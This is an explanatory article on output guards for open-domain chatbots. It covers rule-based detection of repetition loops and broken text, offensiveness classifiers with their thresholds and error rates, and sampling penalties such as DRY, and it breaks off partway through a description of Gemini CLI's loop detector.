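# Output guards for open-domain chatbots: detecting degenerate text by rule and filtering offensive replies with classifiers

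## How a guarded chatbot produces a reply

An open-domain chatbot is a program that talks with users about any topic, with no set task such as booking a table. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) also calls such programs "chit-chat" models or social bots. A language model generates each reply, and operators commonly add guards, which are checks outside the model that can block, replace or cut short a reply. Some guards are simple rules that look for repeated or broken text. Others are output classifiers, trained models that score a reply for offensiveness or harm. In a well-known early failure, Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay in March 2016 and then shut it down for producing offensive language.

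### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. According to course notes from Calvin University, most language models, including GPT, Claude and Gemma, generate text from left to right in this way.

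A chatbot usually picks the next token by sampling, which means choosing at random according to the model's probabilities, often after adjusting them. If the text so far is "My favourite food is" and the model gives "pizza" a probability of 0.3, "pizza" comes up about three times in ten. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the same process in Claude, except that the software considers only the most likely tokens, enough of them for their probabilities to add up to 0.99 or 0.999. This restriction, called top-p sampling, is meant to avoid nonsense.

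An ordinary model also cannot revise tokens it has already written (Google, *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*), so a reply that starts badly has to continue from its bad start. One exception is the experimental model in *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), which generates whole blocks of text at once. It starts from 256 random tokens and refines them all together, and any position can still change along the way. Nearly all the chatbots in the following pages write token by token.

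Older chatbots mostly avoided sending unread replies because their designers wrote templates, all of which a person could read before launch. According to *Viola* (Cho, Shbita and colleagues, 2021), templates guarantee well-formed language, but each new topic takes manual work, and an open conversation has "innumerable possibilities". A generating model has too many possible replies to approve in advance. If ten tokens were plausible at each of twenty positions, there would be roughly 10<sup>20</sup> possible replies to a single message, and the next message would have a new set. Any check on the actual reply therefore has to run once the model has started writing.

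### Two ways for a reply to go wrong

Degeneration is the collapse of generated text into repetition or nonsense. For example, a chatbot asked about its hobbies might reply, "I like hiking because I like hiking because I like hiking because I like hiking." This is a loop, in which the model repeatedly writes the same span. A program can catch it without understanding the words. The reply has fifteen words and thirteen trigrams (runs of three consecutive words), but only four of the trigrams are different, and "I like hiking" occurs four times. A rule that blocks any reply containing the same trigram more than twice would stop it. "More than twice" is the rule's threshold, the count or score at which a guard acts.

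A script can also detect some broken text by counting characters by alphabet. In late August 2025, a misconfiguration at Anthropic occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should rarely have appeared, and some users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. The company added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) describes a bug in the token-choosing step that produced nonsensical word sequences. Counting cannot detect such sequences if the words are real and none of them repeats.

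Offensive text is harder to detect. Suppose a user mentions that her mother has just started driving lessons at sixty, and the chatbot replies, "People that age should stay indoors, where they can't hurt anyone." Every word in the reply is ordinary. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) warns that a list of banned words can't prevent this, because the model can build an unsafe reply entirely out of safe words. Sometimes the reply alone is not enough to judge by. Dinan and colleagues give the example of "I agree with you!", which is pleasant in most conversations but offensive after a hateful statement. The guard therefore has to assess what a reply means, preferably in the context of the conversation, and it usually does this with a classifier trained on labelled examples. Everyone would agree that the hiking reply is broken, but people disagree about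 what is offensive, and the classifier's labels reflect that disagreement.

### One turn through Viola

Viola is a good example of a chatbot with both kinds of guard because its makers describe its parts clearly. A team at the University of Southern California built it for the 2020 Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge, an Amazon competition. Users in the United States could say something like "let's chat" to an Alexa device, talk with a randomly selected competing bot, and then rate it.

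In a sample conversation between Viola's team and the bot, the user asks who is better, Messi or Ronaldo. Amazon's speech recognition turns such a question into text without punctuation. Viola restores the punctuation, identifies names and topics, and looks up information about them. The dialogue manager, which runs the conversation, then uses a template if it recognises certain kinds of request with high confidence. Otherwise, by default, it collects candidate replies from all the available generators, and the user hears only one of them.

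Viola uses several kinds of generators. BlenderBot is a conversational model trained to blend skills such as empathy and knowledge. SpolinBot was trained on improvised theatre, where actors accept what a partner has said and add to it. Amazon supplied two more models. Viola calls each of them five times in parallel, because random sampling gives different replies to the same input, and keeps the replies that arrive within a second. Other generators answer factual questions or fill templates with recent news.

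Guards then remove some of the candidates, and a ranker chooses among the rest. The ranker is a poly-encoder, a model that turns the conversation and each candidate into lists of numbers and scores how well they match. The highest-scoring candidate goes to the speech synthesiser. For the football question, that was SpolinBot's reply: "Ronaldo, he's not very good, but he has a lot of heart." This is a strange thing to say about Ronaldo, but it is neither degenerate nor offensive, so the kinds of guards described here are not designed to stop it.

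Cho and colleagues list four guards:

- a check for candidates too similar to something Viola has already said;
- a count of repeated n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) inside each candidate;
- an offensiveness classifier, an off-the-shelf one that the team preferred to the competition's default;
- a filter for replies that claim a human life, such as having just come back from buying groceries.

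The team wanted fewer of these components. Its stated design philosophy was that "the best component is no component", and it meant to improve the training data until the extra ones became redundant. The ranker was supposed to reject many of the bad replies. To train it, annotators labelled candidates from real conversations, about seven per turn after filtering, as good or bad. The team wrote of the grocery-type replies, "We hope that the polyencoder takes care of this", but added the filter for cases that occurred often. For other problems, simple rules and ready-made tools were easier and more direct.

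The caution seems sensible, since even the best ranker chose a bad reply on roughly three in ten held-out turns with more than one candidate. Annotators labelled 48% of the candidates bad. On those held-out turns, a random pick was good 54.9% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the original poly-encoder and 69.5% for the best version trained on the team's labels. "Bad" meant unsuitable for a friendly and unbiased socialbot, which covers confused and irrelevant replies as well as offensive ones, so these results don't show how often the ranker would have chosen an offensive reply. Cho and colleagues report no trial with the guards switched off, which would have measured this directly.

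### Checking the message and checking the reply

Viola ran its offensiveness classifier on both the user's message and the candidate replies, with the same threshold. If the user's message crossed the threshold, Viola answered with a template expressing discomfort. It dropped any candidate that crossed the threshold and continued with the others.

Prompt moderation and response moderation are different tasks, even when one classifier does both. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a paper on a recent guard model, defines prompt moderation as judging whether the user's request is unsafe, and response moderation as judging whether the reply is unsafe given the prompt. Including the prompt addresses the "I agree with you!" problem, because the classifier can see what the chatbot was agreeing to.

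A check on the user's message can stop a bad exchange before the model writes anything, but it relies on predicting the reply. The remark about a mother's driving lessons would pass any reasonable check, and the insult comes afterwards. The check can also block a rude message that the model might well have answered decently. According to Dinan and colleagues, most offensive-language detection in dialogue up to 2021 concentrated on user input and relied on keywords. Input-only guards are still appearing. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that sits in front of the model and classifies only prompts. A product that used it alone would have no check on what the model wrote.

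### One model with a classifier on either side

Most current systems use one large model, which its developer has trained to avoid harmful replies, instead of choosing among replies from half a dozen generators. Usually, one classifier checks the user's message before it reaches the model, and another checks the model's reply.

Xu and colleagues at Facebook AI Research had already tested a similar system in 2020. One model generated a reply, and a separate classifier could reject it. The classifier also checked the user's messages, and if it flagged either the message or the reply, the system gave a canned response or changed the subject. BlenderBot 3, a later chatbot in the BlenderBot family, kept this design. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) calls its classifier "a second line of defense" and adds that, ideally, the generating model would already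 be safe.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a commercial version for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service. Classifiers check both the prompt and the reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade each as safe, low, medium or high. By default, the filter blocks prompts and replies graded medium or high, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. A blocked prompt returns an error, while a blocked reply usually comes back empty, or stops partway if the application was showing it piece by piece. If the filter is down or too slow, the reply goes out unfiltered, with an error note in the accompanying data that the application's developer has to check for.

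The largest developers add further layers. OpenAI trains its models to be safe, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It also uses classifiers that monitor the two larger models in sensitive domains and can stop an answer during generation, and it scans certain conversations to block unsafe output in real time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier fires, the request goes instead to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. Both companies aim these classifiers more at dangerous knowledge than at rude remarks, but the same structure applies to filtering offensive replies.

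The move from many candidates to one reply makes a guard's mistakes easier for users to notice. Viola's ranker had about seven filtered candidates to choose from on a typical turn, so users often wouldn't notice when the guard wrongly dropped a harmless one. When there is only one reply and the guard wrongly blocks it, the user gets an error, a canned sentence or half an answer.

### Counting a guard's mistakes

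A guard raises a false alarm when it blocks an acceptable reply, and it makes a miss when it lets a bad one through. According to Xu and colleagues, too many false alarms spoil the conversation, and misses let toxic language into it.

Take ten replies, four of them bad. An output classifier gives each a score between 0 and 1. The bad replies score 0.97, 0.91, 0.66 and 0.30, and the acceptable ones 0.78, 0.52, 0.41, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.03. The classifier has the order roughly right, with some overlap in the middle. With the threshold at 0.5, the guard blocks five replies, of which three are bad. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are bad, here three out of five, or 60%. Recall is the share of bad replies that the guard flags, three out of four, or 75%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

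F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The same scores with other thresholds give quite different guards:

| Threshold | Replies blocked | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 75% | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 57% | 100% | 0.73 |

The first two rows have the same F1, but one guard blocks no acceptable replies and misses half the bad ones, while the other catches most of the bad replies and blocks a third of the acceptable ones. Papers on guard models still rely on F1. *GLiGuard* (2026), for example, reports it across nine safety benchmarks, separately for prompts and for replies. F1 is useful for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't show where a product should set its threshold. *HaloGuard 1.0* notes that a consumer chatbot and a research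 environment may need different thresholds on the same scores.

Four bad replies in ten is also a far worse mix than a modern chatbot produces. OpenAI estimated before release that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, would violate its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns without the other safeguards. Over 100,000 turns, a guard that caught every violation but wrongly flagged one in a thousand acceptable replies would block about 100 harmless replies along with the 8.6 bad ones, for a precision of around 8%.

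## Why generated text falls into loops, and what sampling can prevent

After a model first writes "I like hiking because", it could continue in many ways. If it happens to repeat the phrase, the text now contains an example of that repetition, and the model gives the same words a higher probability. A third copy raises that probability further.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, gave eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) an ordinary sentence repeated up to 200 times. At each token, they measured the probability that the model would continue the copy. The odds of continuing rose steeply over the first few copies and, in most cases, slowly after that. By the end, the odds in favour of repeating a typical token were about 400 to 1 for Llama 3.2 3B, the least affected model, and about 66 million to 1 for Gemma 2 9B.

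*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) sorts explanations for repetition into two families. In the first, the cause is the training text. Huayang Li and colleagues trained models in 2023 on portions of text sorted by how repetitive they were, and the models trained on more repetitive portions produced more repetitive output. In the second, the cause is circuits that form inside the network, above all "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever came next. The two are connected, since the amount of repetition in the training text affects whether induction heads form. It remains unclear how much each cause contributes, because the experiments that established causes each trained only a few models by a single recipe.

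Looping is older than chatbots like Viola. In 2019 Ari Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to it by showing that language models produce bland, repetitive text when they keep to the most likely continuations. They proposed top-p sampling to fix this. Sean Welleck and colleagues proposed unlikelihood training, which teaches the model to give repeated text a lower probability. Looping became less severe as models grew and their training conversations improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer.

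### Loops in reasoning models

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine reasoning models on two years of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. They varied the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before sampling. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. They drew 20 answers for each problem and temperature, and labelled an answer as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times.

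Every model looped at low temperature. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on solutions written by the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues point to errors in learning as a key cause. The student also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of its answers to the hardest and 13% of its answers to the easiest.

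Pipis and colleagues trained small models on an artificial maze to see how a learning error becomes a loop. The start leads to a hub with five outgoing paths, one of which reaches the goal. The training examples stepped towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn, but choosing the right path at the hub is hard. A model that cannot tell the five paths apart spreads the 0.7 evenly and gives each path 0.14. Jumping back, at 0.3, is then the most likely move, so greedy decoding returns to the start each time it reaches the hub. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. Their trained model reached the goal in only 5.5% of greedy attempts, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a path at random. With shorter paths, which made the right turn easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

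OpenThinker3-1.5B fell into a similar loop on a contest problem about pairing twelve letters into six two-letter words. It counted the pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word is a sorted pair without ever moving on. When the researchers gave QwQ-32B the unfinished answer, the larger model made progress on it.

Loops can also arise when nothing is hard to learn. In another version of the maze, each training example followed randomly chosen paths from among the five, returning to the start after each dead end. The trained model's probabilities at the hub were off by perhaps 0.05, but they tended to be off in the same direction on every visit, and its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding always takes the top choice, so these small errors can send the model down the same wrong path each time. It reached the goal in 44% of attempts with greedy decoding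 and about 99% at the higher temperatures tested. Pipis and colleagues compare this to an answer in which OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly made the same mistake, reached the same contradiction and started again.

Raising the temperature works well against these small, persistent errors, but less well when the right step is hard to learn. In a version of the first maze whose training examples also included exploration of wrong paths, the model at temperature 1 looped less but still wandered. Its answers averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

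They also tested how a loop strengthens itself by replacing one training example in a thousand with a walk that only looped. This barely affected the start of a new walk, but once the model had completed the loop a few times, the probability of repeating it climbed towards 1. Without the looping examples, that probability stayed roughly constant. A very small amount of repetitive training text may therefore be enough to produce the kind of rise that Chen and Wang measured.

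### When a loop has no way out

Chen and Wang take the loop as given and ask whether the model can still leave it. As long as a loop continues, everyone knows what the text will be, so it is possible to work out in advance the probability of every further step. For a loop of *L* tokens, let *q*<sub>1</sub> to *q*<sub>*L*</sub> be the probabilities that the software picks the looping token at each position, after any adjustments to the model's own figures. The chance of one more full copy is their product:

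*Q* = *q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub> × … × *q*<sub>*L*</sub>

The chance that the loop survives several more copies is the product of the *Q* values for those copies. Suppose the hiking loop is four tokens long and the model gives these probabilities:

| | After 3 copies | After 6 copies |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| "like" | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| "hiking" | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| "because" | 0.85 | 0.91 |
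| Chance of another copy, sampling from all tokens | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Chance of another copy, top-p at 0.9 | 0.93 | 1 |

When sampling can pick any token, the loop is likely to break. Even if the token probabilities stayed where they were after six copies, the loop would have only about a 14% chance of lasting ten more.

Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it takes to reach a total probability of 0.9. After three copies of the phrase, "I", "like" and "hiking" each pass 0.9 alone, so the software discards every alternative and always picks them. "Because" is at 0.85, so the software also keeps the next most likely token. If that token is "and" at 0.06, "because" is picked with probability 0.85 / 0.91, or about 0.93, and the reply can leave the loop only if "and" is picked instead. After six copies, "because" has reached 0.91, so "and" is discarded too and the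 reply repeats until it hits the length limit.

Chen and Wang call this a lock. They prove that, for any top-p setting above 0.5, a position locks exactly when the model's own probability for the looping token reaches the setting. A low temperature reduces the probability needed. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-p at 0.9, a probability of 0.823 is enough. Anthropic's top-p settings for Claude, 0.99 and 0.999, would delay a lock but not rule it out. Locking is a weakness in top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced to prevent degeneration.

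In the tests with pasted copies, between 71% and 100% of the spans, depending on the model, were still locked at the end under top-p at 0.9. None locked when sampling from all tokens. But turning off top-p doesn't do much on its own. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for 360 structured outputs, such as tables, lists and records in JSON (a common data format). With the developer's recommended settings, 59 of them looped until the limit of 3,000 tokens. With no top-p and the same temperature of 0.6, 53 still did. Sampling from all tokens makes it possible to leave a loop, but when the probability of leaving is tiny, the reply will usually reach its length limit first. Temperature 1 reduced the number of loops to 24. On Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 54 to zero, but the model then produced only 47% of the items the prompts had requested, down from 66%.

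### Lowering the scores of repeated tokens

A model computes a raw score for every token, and the software converts these scores into probabilities. Subtracting 1 from a token's score divides its odds by about 2.7. The software can therefore discourage repetition without retraining the model, by changing scores just before it samples.

| Method | Effect on a candidate token's score | Strength as a loop continues |
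|---|---|---|
| N-gram blocking | Rules out any token that would complete an n-gram already in the text | Absolute |
| Repetition penalty | If the token has appeared, divides a positive score by a constant such as 1.1, or multiplies a negative score by it | Limited |
| Presence penalty | Subtracts a constant if the token has appeared | Fixed |
| Frequency penalty | Subtracts a constant for each time the token has appeared | Grows steadily, unless the software counts only recent tokens |
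| DRY ("don't repeat yourself") | Subtracts more the longer the repeated run that the token would extend | Grows exponentially, with an exception for formatting |

A fixed penalty can fail against a strong loop. If a looping token has a probability of 0.99, its odds are 99 to 1. A presence penalty of 1 reduces the odds to about 36 to 1, which is still a probability of 0.97, so top-p at 0.9 still discards every other token. The penalty only raises the probability needed for a lock from 0.9 to 0.961. On ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77% of the test spans locked.

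A frequency penalty over the whole text eventually broke every loop, because it grows with each repetition. But it also grows for every common word and punctuation mark, and even a mild penalty of 0.1 cut the share of requested items that Llama 3.1 8B produced from 66% to 43%. By default, llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models on one's own computer, counts only the last 64 tokens, which caps the penalty and leaves most loops unbroken.

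*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) reports these limits at a Chinese financial software company, where a language model with greedy decoding was used to explain banking code. The model looped when writing business rules, listing the functions that a piece of code calls, and drawing diagrams, where it kept repeating "endif". Work that normally took 28 minutes sometimes took 160. With a presence penalty of 1.2, none of 30 business-rule cases looped, compared with four and nine in two earlier sets of 30. The penalty didn't work for the other two tasks.

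Beam search, which keeps several partial texts going at once and compares their total probabilities, worked for all three tasks. When the search was set to stop as soon as it had five finished texts, none of 20 runs looped, compared with 17 of 22 under greedy decoding. Without that setting, six of ten runs looped. This was surprising, because Holtzman and colleagues had found that beam search tends to produce repetitive text, and a few dozen runs on one company's code are little evidence that it would help a chatbot. Further training on pairs of clean and repetitive outputs also nearly eliminated the loops in all three tasks, but took 15 to 18 hours of GPU time per task.

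### How DRY works

All of the penalties so far except n-gram blocking apply to single tokens. They treat "hiking" the same way whether it continues a loop or starts a new thought. N-gram blocking applies to sequences, but it prevents every repeat, including a name or quotation that has to appear twice in the reply.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed DRY in 2024 as something in between, and several programs for running open models, including llama.cpp, have adopted it. Before each new token, the software looks at the end of the text and searches for earlier places where the same run of tokens occurred. It then penalises whichever token came next on those occasions. If the matching run is *m* tokens long, the rule is:

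new score = old score − λ × *b*<sup>*m* − *a*</sup>, if *m* is at least *a*

The usual values are λ = 0.8, *b* = 1.75 and *a* = 2. Suppose the reply so far is "I like hiking because I like hiking". The last three words repeat the first three, and "because" came next the first time, so "because" now loses 0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4 points, which cuts its odds to about a quarter of what they were. If the model writes it anyway and completes another "I like hiking", the match grows to seven words and the penalty on the next "because" rises to 13.1, which divides its odds by roughly 500,000. A token that would not continue an earlier sequence keeps its score.

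In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) compared DRY with the older methods on three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their main measure was the repeated-suffix rate, the share of steps at which the new token extends a run of at least four tokens that has already occurred. They also tested some of the methods with the much larger Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

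| Method | Repeated-suffix rate | GSM8K accuracy, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.124 | 92.1% |
| Presence penalty | 0.112 | not reported |
| Frequency penalty | 0.097 | not reported |
| Repetition penalty | 0.083 | 88.4% |
| DRY | 0.065 | 92.0% |
| N-gram blocking (4 tokens) | 0.043 | 81.2% |

The measure somewhat overstates DRY's benefit, because it counts almost exactly what DRY penalises and also counts harmless repeats. Other evidence still suggests that DRY reduces looping. A placebo that changed scores equally often, but without checking for repeats, left the rate at 0.121. Human raters compared pairs of replies from the 7-billion-parameter model with and without DRY, and judged the DRY reply better at avoiding loops in 48% of comparisons and worse in 7%.

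### The formatting exception

Some text has to repeat words, such as the speakers' names in a script or, sometimes, the opening of each line in a list. DRY therefore has a set of "sequence breakers", by default the line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. It never penalises these or lets a match run across them. Weidmann and colleagues found that DRY penalised tokens required by the format at 28.4% of steps in structured text without breakers, and at 1.2% with them.

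Chen and Wang showed that the exception limits the penalty on a class of loops. If a match cannot cross a breaker, its length depends on the distance between breakers, however many times the loop repeats. When the longest stretch without a breaker is *g* tokens, the penalty cannot exceed 0.8 × 1.75<sup>*g* − 3</sup>. This limit is 4.3 for six tokens and 13.1 for eight. A loop of short lines, such as a packing list that repeats "socks: two pairs" forever, gets a penalty at the low end of this range.

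Chen and Wang tested this by inserting a colon, which DRY treats as a breaker, at regular intervals into repeated sentences. With a colon after every six tokens, 61% of the spans that were locked under top-p stayed locked under DRY. With a colon after every eight, only one span in 415 did. When they used semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY unlocked all 2,843 spans. In text that six models wrote freely, 199 loops survived DRY, and none had a stretch of more than seven tokens without a breaker. This weakness matters most for lists, tables, dialogue and data. On ordinary prose prompts, DRY removed every loop on the two models tested.

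Dropping the breakers closes the gap but damages the format. On JSON tasks, the share of Qwen3-4B's outputs that a program could read fell from 31% to 18%. Chen and Wang instead added a count of how many times the same thing has happened. The software takes the last 24 tokens, finds every earlier place where the same 24 occurred, breakers included, and counts how often the candidate token came next. From a count *c* of two, the penalty is:

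0.8 × 3<sup>*c* − 2</sup>

At a count of six, this penalty is 64.8. Opening a lock would have taken a penalty of at most 37.6 on any test span, across all the models. The software applies either this penalty or DRY's, whichever is larger.

In a test on 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 348 contained a loop with the default settings, 167 with DRY, and 34 with DRY plus the count. The number of loops that ran to the length limit fell from 319 with the default settings to 150 with DRY and zero with DRY plus the count. On the two models where loop length was measured, the remaining loops typically ended after five or six copies.

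With or without the count, DRY does not distinguish loops from repetition the user asked for. When prompts asked for a sentence repeated several times, or for a song with the same chorus after each verse, both versions reduced the success rate from above 90% to about 10%.

### Does DRY harm reasoning?

Weidmann and colleagues conclude that DRY is safe to leave on by default in general-purpose chat, but Chen and Wang found that it made small models much worse at mathematics. Only Chen and Wang used MATH-500, a harder set of problems than GSM8K.

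| Study | Model | Test | Without DRY | With DRY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidmann and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | GSM8K | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Chen and Wang | Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% |
| Chen and Wang | Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% |
| Chen and Wang | Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% |
| Chen and Wang | Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% |

Both studies used the same values of λ, *b* and *a*. Weidmann and colleagues had DRY search the last 1,024 tokens for matches, while Chen and Wang had it search the last 4,096. The longer search explains at most part of the difference in their results. When Chen and Wang shortened it to 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B recovered 5 points on MATH-500 but was still 9 points below its normal score, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed.

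This leaves model size and problem difficulty. Size probably matters, since on GSM8K the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost five points and the 70-billion one lost almost nothing, although the two models are from different generations and the studies' other settings may have differed. Neither study tested a large model with DRY on hard problems, so the effect there is unknown.

DRY fairly clearly does the damage because it penalises repetition, and a mathematical derivation copies the same expression from line to line. On one problem, Qwen3-4B derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. It ran out of tokens on 58 of the 85 MATH-500 problems that it lost with DRY.

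The count also works without the rest of DRY. It brought both models back to within about a point of their normal accuracy on both tests. With the count alone, 92 of the 1,800 structured outputs contained a loop and one ran to the limit. This looks like the better choice for a chatbot that reasons before it replies. Chen and Wang recommend combining the count with the rest of DRY for long lists, where DRY's own penalty pushes the model towards new items.

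### What still needs detecting

Even with the best of these settings, a user can see the same line five or six times before the loop ends. All of them work only on exact copies. DRY does not stop a model from rewording the same point in every paragraph, as Weidmann and colleagues acknowledge. Adding the count to DRY on Qwen3-4B made repetitive outputs rarer overall, but it slightly raised the share of structured outputs that had no exact loop but consisted mostly of near-identical lines, from 8.9% to 12.2%.

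The usual repetition penalties don't work on some models. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that reads and writes single bytes, of which there are only 256. Presence and frequency penalties had no effect on its loops, because every common byte appears within a few steps and the penalties lower all their scores together. Banning repeated byte sequences would have interfered with 41% of the steps in normal text. The developers instead run a loop detector that doesn't change the scores and triggers a circuit breaker when it finds a loop.

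Detection can also make an intervention more effective. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *LoopGuard* that during a loop, parts of the model's attention fix on the repeated text at the end of its cache, the stored record of earlier tokens that it consults at each step. The system, also called LoopGuard, checks the last 256 tokens for low variety, high compressibility and a streak of very confident predictions. If at least two of these signs appear and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated stretch from the cache. On two small models, with greedy decoding and prompts designed to cause loops, this cut the share of looping outputs from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7%. A version that pruned the cache constantly, without waiting for signs of a loop, still left 80% of outputs looping. Ordinary conversations would loop far less often even without intervention.

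A sampling setting can also fail to reach the model. Wang and colleagues found that one program in their system was not correctly passing the sampling settings to the program that ran the model. They recommend checking which values the model actually receives and monitoring the output for repetition.

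## Writing rules that detect repeated and broken text

A rule for detecting loops needs only the text of the reply, so it works the same way for any model and any sampling settings. The usual rule counts n-grams:

1. Put the reply in lower case, remove the punctuation and split it into words.
2. List every run of *n* consecutive words. A reply of *w* words has *w* − *n* + 1 of them.
3. Count how often each run occurs.
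4. Reject the reply if any count is above the threshold.

With the trigrams and threshold of two from the earlier hiking example, the rule rejects "I love the beach because I love the beach because I love the beach". The reply's 14 words form 12 trigrams. "I love the" and "love the beach" each occur three times, and three other trigrams occur twice.

A variant measures what share of the n-grams repeat an earlier one:

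repeat share = 1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams)

The beach reply has 5 distinct trigrams out of 12, so its repeat share is 58%. Most ordinary replies of this length repeat no trigrams.

The rule also rejects replies that should contain repetition. If a user asks for the lyrics of "Happy Birthday", a correct answer is "Happy birthday to you, happy birthday to you, happy birthday dear Anna, happy birthday to you." Its most frequent trigrams occur three times, as in the beach loop, so no threshold on the count can reject one reply and accept the other. The repeat share is 43%, because 6 of the 14 trigrams repeat an earlier one. A threshold of 50% would separate the two replies, but only narrowly, and a chant that repeats one line four times would exceed it.

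Very short loops need their own rule. In *AntiGravity producing repeated hallucination loops and stopping execution after recent app update*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding program, describes output such as "his his his". Those three words contain only one trigram, and a word must appear five times in a row before the same trigram occurs three times. A limit on consecutive repeats of a word would catch the loop sooner, but it could also flag phrases that are normal in conversation, such as "ha ha ha" and "very, very, very".

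### Thresholds for short and long replies

Cho and colleagues don't give the limits for Viola's n-gram count or say how often the check was wrong. Low limits make sense for a socialbot that speaks a sentence or two at a time. In a thousand-word answer, common phrases such as "one of the" can easily occur three times, and the beach rule would then reject good text.

At the other extreme, Pipis and colleagues flagged a reasoning model's answer only if the same run of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. The beach reply is too short to contain even one such run. A looping sentence of 15 tokens would have to continue for 19 × 15 + 30 = 315 tokens before the rule caught it. That is a small part of an answer that can reach 30,000 tokens, but it is longer than many complete chatbot replies. The researchers required only ten occurrences for ordinary chat models, which wrote shorter answers.

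They also tried other settings on the same greedy-decoded answers. The table gives the share of answers each setting flagged for three reasoning models: the small OpenThinker3-1.5B, its teacher QwQ-32B, and a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

| Length of run | Occurrences needed | OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 10 | 84% | 49% | 64% |
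| 10 tokens | 20 | 59% | 16% | 47% |
| 10 tokens | 40 | 38% | 6% | 41% |
| 20 tokens | 20 | 33% | 4% | 40% |
| 30 tokens | 20 | 30% | 4% | 37% |
| 40 tokens | 20 | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| 30 tokens | 60 | 27% | 3% | 22% |

The loosest rule flags every answer that the 30-token rule flags, plus some others. Pipis and colleagues inspected answers that only the loosest rule had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the expression (33/(2√14))*y*. If all the extra flags were wrong, false alarms would make up about 64% of the loosest rule's flags for OpenThinker3-1.5B and 92% for QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B is the stronger model and loops less, so a larger share of its flags are mistakes. A threshold chosen on a weak model may therefore work poorly on a stronger one.

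When the rule requires 20 occurrences, the results hardly change between runs of 20 and 40 tokens. A team setting its own threshold can look for a similar range, because stable results suggest that few answers are close to the threshold. Strict rules can also miss repeated text. Requiring 60 occurrences cut the figure for the Qwen model from 37% to 22%. One likely reason is the 30,000-token limit, which fits 60 copies only if each is 500 tokens or shorter.

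The repeat share has a different problem with long replies, because good text early in the reply lowers it. Suppose a chatbot writes 300 good words and then repeats a five-word phrase ten times. Only 43 of the 348 trigrams are repeats, a share of 12%. The share over the last 50 words is 90%, so it is better to calculate it over the most recent text than over the whole reply.

Recording where the first copy begins also helps, because the guard can then remove only the repetition and keep any answer that came before it. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models, for example, often found and presented the answer, then got stuck repeating lines like "We'll produce answer in plain text."

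### Hashed chunks and compression

Counting every n-gram in a long answer takes memory, and the count alone ignores how close together the copies are. Gemini CLI, a Google program for using Gemini models from the command line, takes both into account. Google (2025) describes the steps in comments in the code:

1. Add each new piece of text to a running history, and drop the oldest text when the history gets too long.
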